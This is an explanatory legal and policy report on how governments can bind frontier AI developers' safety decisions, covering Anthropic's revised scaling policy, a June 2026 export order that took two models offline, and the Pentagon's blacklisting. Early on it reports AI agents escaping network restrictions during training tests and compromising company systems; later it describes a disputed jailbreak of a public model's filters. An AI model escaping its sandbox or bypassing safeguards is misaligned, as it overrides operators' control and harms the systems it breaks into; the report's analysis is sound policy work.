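# How governments can legally control AI developers' safety decisions

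## Which safety decisions are at stake and how law can bind them

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each law sets its own threshold, so the list of companies varies from law to law. A frontier developer decides whether to train a model, whether its own staff may use it, whether to release it and to whom, and when to restrict, pause or withdraw it. These are safety decisions when they depend on the harm the model might do. In the United States, the companies have made nearly all of these decisions themselves, under rules they wrote and can change. Law can move some of that authority to public officials, or leave it with the companies and attach duties to it.

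### From training to withdrawal

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run. The company also makes smaller decisions about how large the run should be, which tasks the model practises on, and what test result would lead the company to stop. A model can be dangerous at this stage, before anyone outside the company has used it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

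Next, the company judges what the model can do. This is a safety decision as well as a measurement, because the precautions depend on the result. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A developer can then use the model internally for its own research, including research on the next model, without releasing it. Release is a separate decision, and the developer must also decide who gets access and which filters block dangerous requests. After release, the developer can still tighten the filters, suspend the model or withdraw it, unless it has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work). Nobody can recall the weights once other people have copied them.

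Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, some as small as classifying an incident as minor. An official whose power begins at release can therefore act only after the earlier decisions have been made.

### Who decides today, and Anthropic's dropped pledge

Most of these choices fall under a safety framework, a developer's written rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

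Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can elect directors, are told of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. A later version, from April 2026, lets the trust request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't block the company's decisions.

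Many readers took earlier versions of Anthropic's policy as a promise to stop. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the measures weren't ready. But the first version had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on the way to causing a global catastrophe, as Williams and Freund explain in a footnote. The second version widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

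On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. It reasoned that the overall risk depends on every developer, so a company pausing alone would let whoever had the weakest protections take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an Anthropic executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

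Anthropic's remaining commitment in version 3.0 is to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts only as long as the company believes it has a significant lead.
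- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It then delays until it matches their precautions.

Anthropic says it wants to prepare for a close race in which at least one rival is careless. That case falls under neither heading, and the policy does not require a delay there, although the company clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

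On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In safety documentation dated one day earlier, the company judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which quotes the amendment, notes that both statements can be true. But Anthropic made both judgements, and under version 3.0 a third judgement, about how close its rivals are, determines whether anything slows down.

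Commentators differed on whether Anthropic broke a promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that everything depends on trust because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time.

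For the legal question, the procedure for changing Anthropic's policy matters more than the quarrel. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. No outsider has to agree. Anthropic lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Several of the changes were minor, and one added scrutiny by giving the trust a say over outside review, but the company always decides whether to make a change.

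### Should officials have the last word?

Anthropic itself makes much of the case for public control. If no developer can be expected to stop alone, only someone with authority over all of them can make them stop together. Version 3.0 recommends giving third parties the power to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, goes further and wants mandatory testing for four kinds of risk, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026): cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

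A second reason is financial. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. A company with such obligations is a poor judge of whether to delay its own product, even if everyone in it is sincere. Judging its own models also gives a company an incentive that an outside official does not have. Anthropic found that its old rule gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration would trigger very costly precautions or a pause.

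Opponents fear that officials would misuse the power. An official who can halt a model because it is dangerous can also halt it because its maker has annoyed the government, and if the evidence is secret, the public may never learn the real reason. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar concern about overreach in 1992, when Congress renewed the Defense Production Act. He objected that using the statute to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the legal research institute LawAI, cites his objection in discussing whether the statute could apply to AI.

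Officials may also know too little to make safety decisions well. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and a legislature is unlikely to do better. Supporters of public control would partly address this by making the developer prove its case, so that officials judge an argument instead of devising the test. Governments would still need people who can recognise a bad argument, and many of those people work for the companies.

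The third fear is capture, where the regulated industry steers its regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate companies that they also depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. Companies also help write the rules. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model. Mowshowitz, who reports the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected instead that the bill would have displaced so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

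Foreign competition complicates both positions, since an American order doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly for that reason, but asks for legislation to slow development. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, has published an argument for narrow intervention that draws on his advice to "intervene as surgically as possible."

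Much of the disagreement is about which mistake is easier to undo. An official who wrongly delays a model can lift the order, though the delay will have lost money and perhaps slowed medical progress, while a company that wrongly releases a model may be unable to undo the release. This difference is a reason to give governments some power to stop a model, but only if that power is subject to review, because it is also hard to rein in a government that has learned to punish companies at will.

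### Four routes of control

Formal subordination is a legal relation in which an official may order, approve or veto a company's decision and the company must obey. In export licensing, for example, the US Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items, and a company needs a licence to ship the advanced chips on that list to China. The department can block the sale by refusing the licence. In June 2026, it used export-control law to issue the order that took two Anthropic models offline.

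Appointment power is a legal right to choose, approve or remove the people who make or review a company's decisions. The President, with the Senate's consent, appoints most of the directors of Amtrak, the American passenger railway company, and those directors then run it without needing an order for each decision. A government can obtain a similar right over a private company through a golden share, a small or special shareholding that carries vetoes or board seats out of proportion to its size.

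Informal influence is pressure that changes a company's decision without a binding order. In April 1962, after U.S. Steel raised its prices, President Kennedy publicly attacked the increase, the Pentagon began to steer contracts to other steelmakers, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry. The company withdrew the increase within three days, without being ordered to. This example suggests that informal pressure often works because the government has formal powers over other matters, such as contracts and antitrust enforcement. White House requests to test AI models and the voluntary accord of September 2026 are also forms of informal influence.

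Under binding oversight, the company still makes the decision but has enforceable duties to disclose, to report, to admit inspectors or auditors, or to follow a written safety framework. American securities law, for example, requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose material risks to investors. Anthropic announced in such a disclosure that it had met its research threshold. The filing informed investors of this judgement but gave them no right to overrule it.

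A law that requires a company to follow its own framework can come close to a stop order, which is an enforceable instruction not to train, use or release a model, or to withdraw it. Such a law makes a pause enforceable if the framework promises one, but not if the company has deleted that promise.

### Where an official's authority comes from

American officials need legal authority for any binding order, and the leading case is again about steel. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman faced a steelworkers' strike and ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Congress had passed no law authorising the seizure, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected such a power. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. It held that the President's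 power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. Justice Robert Jackson added, in an opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorisation and weakest when he acts against its will.

So a president who wants to stop an AI model has to find a statute that fits. LawAI concluded that the candidate statutes, even combined, could not support a full licensing system for frontier models, which would almost certainly require a new law. One candidate is the Defense Production Act, which also dates from the Korean War and lets the President prioritize certain contracts and allocate materials for the national defence. In theory, an administration could allocate chips only to developers that meet safety conditions, or order other developers to put different work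 first. LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive reading. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the priority power to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop production.

President Biden relied on the same act's power to collect information in Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on training, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests. Critics objected that the act concerns production, not restriction. LawAI thought that argument was weak but found the indefinite reporting duty historically unusual. No court settled the question before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

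Constitutional rights limit what officials may do even under a valid statute. The First Amendment protects speech, so if an official uses a legal power to withdraw dangerous models to punish a developer for criticising the government, the developer can challenge the order. Developers can also argue that the amendment covers some of what a model produces, or some of what a law compels them to publish, but courts have not settled how far that protection goes. The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to follow fair procedure before it deprives anyone of liberty or property, and to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. American states can pass their own safety laws without authorisation from Congress, but Congress can displace them, which lawyers call preemption.

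The European Commission, the EU's executive, has only the powers that the treaties and EU legislation give it, and the EU's courts can annul its decisions. Chinese regulators have broad discretion to allow or refuse an AI service. They work for a state directed by the Communist Party, and no Chinese court can strike down a national statute as unconstitutional.

### Five questions for comparing legal powers

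Legal powers with similar names can differ a great deal in practice, and five questions bring the differences out.

1. Who decides? It may be a president, a minister, an agency, a state attorney general, a director with a government mandate, or still the company.
2. What triggers the power? Some powers need a finding of danger or a breach of a rule, and others need only an official's opinion that national security is at stake.
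3. Which decisions does it reach? A power over exports or sales may leave training and internal use untouched.
4. What follows if the company refuses? The answer can be a fine, a lost contract, a court injunction, a criminal charge or nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also ask whether anyone has ever used or tested the power, since until then it is only a claim.
5. Who reviews the official? Judicial review is a court's power to examine an official's decision and set it aside, and its value to a developer depends on whether the judge can see the evidence and rule before the company has lost its customers.

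## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Within hours Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. This was a clear case of formal subordination, since the company disagreed with the order but obeyed it under threat of prosecution. The order's legal basis is uncertain, because Congress wrote export law with shipments of goods and transfers of technology in mind, and no court has decided whether it also covers people who use an AI model over the internet.

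### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

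The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before sending either model to "any destination worldwide" or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a lawsuit over the order. Anthropic disabled both models that night and left its older ones running.

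Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that his letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, American or foreign, but said it was still coordinating with the government on which of them could have it.

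Lutnick's second letter to restore access was based on promises from Anthropic. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models as well as Mythos and Fable, the two covered by the order. In its own, more detailed list of commitments, Anthropic said it would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its staff would work alongside the government's testers, and it would set aside computing power for government research.

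Anthropic also changed the product by adding a new classifier, a smaller AI system trained to detect and block dangerous requests. By the company's figures, it stops the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane pointed out. The precise terms of the commitments are not public, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic has kept them.

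### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarised three days after the order. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. He said the technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and issued the export order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused.

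Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without any bypass. After two more weeks of work, Anthropic confirmed that Amazon researchers had written the report. It also said that Fable 5 had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. But it said every model it tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

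Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because neither Amazon's report nor the government's evaluation is public. Anthropic ran the comparisons with other models itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the department's evaluators thought better of Fable 5's original filters than one would expect from the order.

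Still, a comparison with weaker models shows only that this particular result was harmless. An official could reasonably worry that someone who got past the filters once might do it again and reach the full abilities of the underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic replies that it deliberately sets its filters to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and that the bypass got no further than this safety margin. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, although Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

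Officials may also have worried about who had Mythos 5. Semafor reported American concern that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick also mentioned that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That worry fits export law better than a worry about Fable 5's filters, but it would not explain why the public model had to go offline as well.

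Some observers suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the government left comparable models from other companies alone. These facts are reason for suspicion, but they don't establish Lutnick's motive.

### How a private letter can impose a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to control the export of American goods, software and technology, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations. Some items are on a control list and need a licence for particular destinations. Other exports need a licence only because of who will receive the item or how they will use it.

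BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter stating that a specified kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a federal regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it wrote a public rule. The June 2026 order was new in that it covered every foreign national worldwide.

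Lutnick cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out.

- **15 C.F.R. 744.22** lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela.
- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)** allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

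The first provision fits the order poorly because it concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, while the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a French student in Boston. Lutnick told Anthropic that he feared the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, but he didn't say which intelligence uses they made possible. The department could answer that a ban limited to a few countries is easy to evade when a company can't tell who its users are. That may justify some extra breadth, but a ban on all foreigners is far broader than one aimed at China's military.

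### Why Americans lost access too

The order restricted access to both models for foreigners in the United States, but not for Americans there. It covered those foreigners through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Under the rule, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

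Ordinary exporters can check a shipping address or an employee's papers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify the nationality of its huge number of users in real time. Many requests don't come directly from a person. A company may have built the model into a sales platform or coding tool that its foreign staff use, or into software that forwards requests automatically, and the National Law Review (2026) warned businesses that the rule could reach all of these. The order was already in force, and the statute allows prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations, so switching the models off entirely was the only safe way to comply.

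The order also applied inside Anthropic, whose foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June. Rozenshtein observed that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. The order did not forbid training, and American staff could keep working with the models. Export law therefore gave Lutnick a good deal of power over release and some over internal use, but he would have needed other authority to stop the next training run.

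### Is using a model remotely an export?

A user who sends a question to Fable 5 receives only an answer. The model runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and its weights stay there.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the department's authority plausible, but with reservations. He separated three things the government might be controlling. The model's weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers. The model's answers are a harder case. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps somebody build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. He thought it "far from clear" that access to the running model was an export at all. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the department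 would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to keep controlled information out of the answers, so the legal case depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

He was writing before the text of the letter was public. The Harvard Law Review essay appeared afterwards. The text undermines the theory about answers, because Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the two models by name, without mentioning particular outputs or identifying any controlled item that they might help someone make.

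The essay's main objection is that using Fable 5 may not count as a "release", the term on which the deemed-export rule depends. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either, because the technology has not been revealed. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. If using the model is not a release, the department had no authority over foreign users inside the United States.

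The government's best answer is distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If a rival can rebuild much of a model from its answers, access begins to look like a slow transfer of technology. The Harvard essay counters with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude it from the deemed-export rule. The analogy is good but not conclusive, because regulators deliberately exempted object code and have never addressed access to AI models.

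The essay also objects that the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and that Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the general public. This objection is weaker because Anthropic let people use the model without giving anyone a copy. An opponent of the order can't easily argue both that users never receive the model and that Anthropic had already distributed it to them.

For users abroad, the question is whether anything left the country. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the regulations don't generally control remote access unless a controlled item is exported with it, but remote access to controlled technology can count as an export. The order looks sound for foreign employees who handle the weights, but for the public, at home or abroad, the objections seem stronger than the defence.

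### The House bill on remote access

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted to give BIS power over remote access because members thought it had none. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Members were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres.

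Opponents of the June order can cite that debate, but courts give limited weight to what legislators in 2026 believe about a 2018 statute. Congress also hasn't rejected this power, whereas it had rejected the one President Truman claimed over the steel mills. And a bill can simply clarify existing law.

The House version would cover any foreign person's access through a network to an American-controlled item, if the Commerce Secretary determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It wouldn't be limited to listed items, hostile countries or users outside the United States. If it became law, a secretary could repeat most of the June order without relying on a broad reading of the word "release".

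The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is far narrower. It applies only to items on the control list, and only when people or companies tied to certain countries reach them from abroad through rented computing infrastructure. It would also expire after ten years. Fable 5 was not a listed item, Anthropic was selling a finished service, and most of its foreign users had no connection with those countries. The choice between the two versions therefore matters a great deal for frontier developers, although the bill is usually discussed as a chip measure. As of mid-November, the Senate had not passed it, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

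### What a court could have reviewed

A company that objects to a federal decision normally relies on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a court set aside an agency's action if it is arbitrary, goes beyond the statute or skips a required procedure. The Export Control Reform Act removes most of this protection by exempting functions under it from the 1946 law's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821). Anthropic therefore had no ordinary way to ask a judge whether Lutnick had misread the evidence, or why he had spared other developers' models. A commentary for the Cato Institute objected that the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike, but a company would struggle to bring that complaint to court under this statute.

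A company can still bring two narrower claims. It can argue that officials violated the Constitution, for instance by punishing it for what it had said. It can also argue that the department acted wholly outside its powers, but courts rarely accept this. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the challenger must show that the agency defied a specific prohibition in the law. Proving that Lutnick's reading of "release" was the weaker one might not be enough.

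Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued in Washington on 23 June. It employed developers in Canada and had lost access to a model it was building its product on. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) and The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion argued the order exceeded the export statute and asked the judge to vacate it. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case before any judge ruled on that argument. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Legion's lawyer as saying that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

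An agency can often end a lawsuit this way. In a dispute over arms-export licences, which fall under a different statute, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment after the State Department gave up its policy of refusing a company's applications. Courts sometimes refuse to dismiss a case if the government could easily resume what it was doing, and Legion could have cited Lutnick's reservation to argue for that. But Legion had its model back and little reason to pay for a test case. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had even stronger reasons to negotiate.

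The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump* would help a future challenger somewhat. The Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency, does not let him impose tariffs. Three of the six justices relied on the principle that Congress must clearly grant a power of vast economic importance before a president can claim it. A developer could argue that a power to license exports doesn't clearly include a power to withdraw an online service from the market.

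The tariff case is only partly comparable. It involved taxation, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, whereas Congress clearly did give the Commerce Department control over exports, and the dispute is about how broadly to read the word "export". The ruling also does not restore the judicial review that the export statute removes. The emergency statute is not a promising substitute for the export statute either, because it forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

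### Questions in Congress and the threat of another letter

With judicial review largely unavailable, officials had to explain themselves to Congress. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could return. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, section 4817 requires before the department treats something as an emerging technology.

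Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said at a hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send an "is informed" letter. S&P Global (2026) also reported that he denied the order was "based on a phone call", after a lawmaker asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said that the government had made its own assessment and that CAISI was the body responsible for such work.

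His answer may be right about these letters in general, but it doesn't settle the members' question, because Lutnick had also relied on section 4817. If that section requires a wider process before a model counts as an emerging technology, the department can't avoid that process by choosing a quicker way to notify the company.

By early December 2026 no second order against an AI model had become public. One may still have been issued, since "is informed" letters are confidential and the public knew of the first only from Anthropic. The threat of a letter can also be enough to make developers cooperate. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate with its voluntary testing scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". By then OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to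 vetted partners at the government's request.

In November BIS issued a public rule on remote access, but it put the licence requirement on chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule doesn't make answering a foreigner's question an export. It also deleted the control-list entry for the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had created that entry in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. Unless BIS writes a new entry or Congress passes the House bill, an official who wants to use export law to take a model offline will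 probably have to send another private letter.

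## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the two court rulings

Three and a half months before the export order, a different department, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), pressed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards and allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the department blacklisted it. No official ordered the company to change a model, but keeping its restrictions meant losing government customers and many of their contractors. Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts under two statutes, winning in California in August 2026 and losing in Washington in September.

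### Two refusals and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history, most of which is undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

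In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Both refusals were safety decisions, although the first also reflected a view about civil liberties.

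Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

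The next afternoon President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment after the announcement, on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed designations under two statutes on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

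### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. Judge Lin fully accepted this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company. Losing the agreement alone would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years.

The February announcements threatened far more because they reached Anthropic's private customers. The company estimated that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers wrote to it in alarm. One partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract that had nothing to do with weapons. A developer may well keep a restriction that puts one contract at risk, but it has much more reason to drop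 the restriction if it could lose every customer who also sells to the military.

In Judge Lin's view, these measures were so broad that they became a penalty rather than a purchasing decision. Trump's ban was permanent and covered agencies with no role in national security. Hegseth's announcement amounted to a secondary boycott, because it required companies to cut off Anthropic to keep their own business with the military, even if their dealings with Anthropic had nothing to do with the military. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the boycott. Federal purchasing rules also have procedures for suspending or excluding an unreliable contractor, which normally give the company notice and a chance to respond.

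The line is harder to draw for a ban limited to defence work. A department that doesn't want Claude in its weapons software has the same reason to refuse it from a subcontractor, so a rule about what contractors may use on military projects is partly a buyer's choice. But in practice such a rule can affect contractors' other work too. The standard contract clause forbids the use of excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review says that nobody knows whether this covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and that some contractors will probably drop Anthropic entirely.

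In the California case, Justice Department lawyers said that the designation at issue would not stop defence contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth had announced the opposite and had never withdrawn that statement.

### "An adversary" and "any person"

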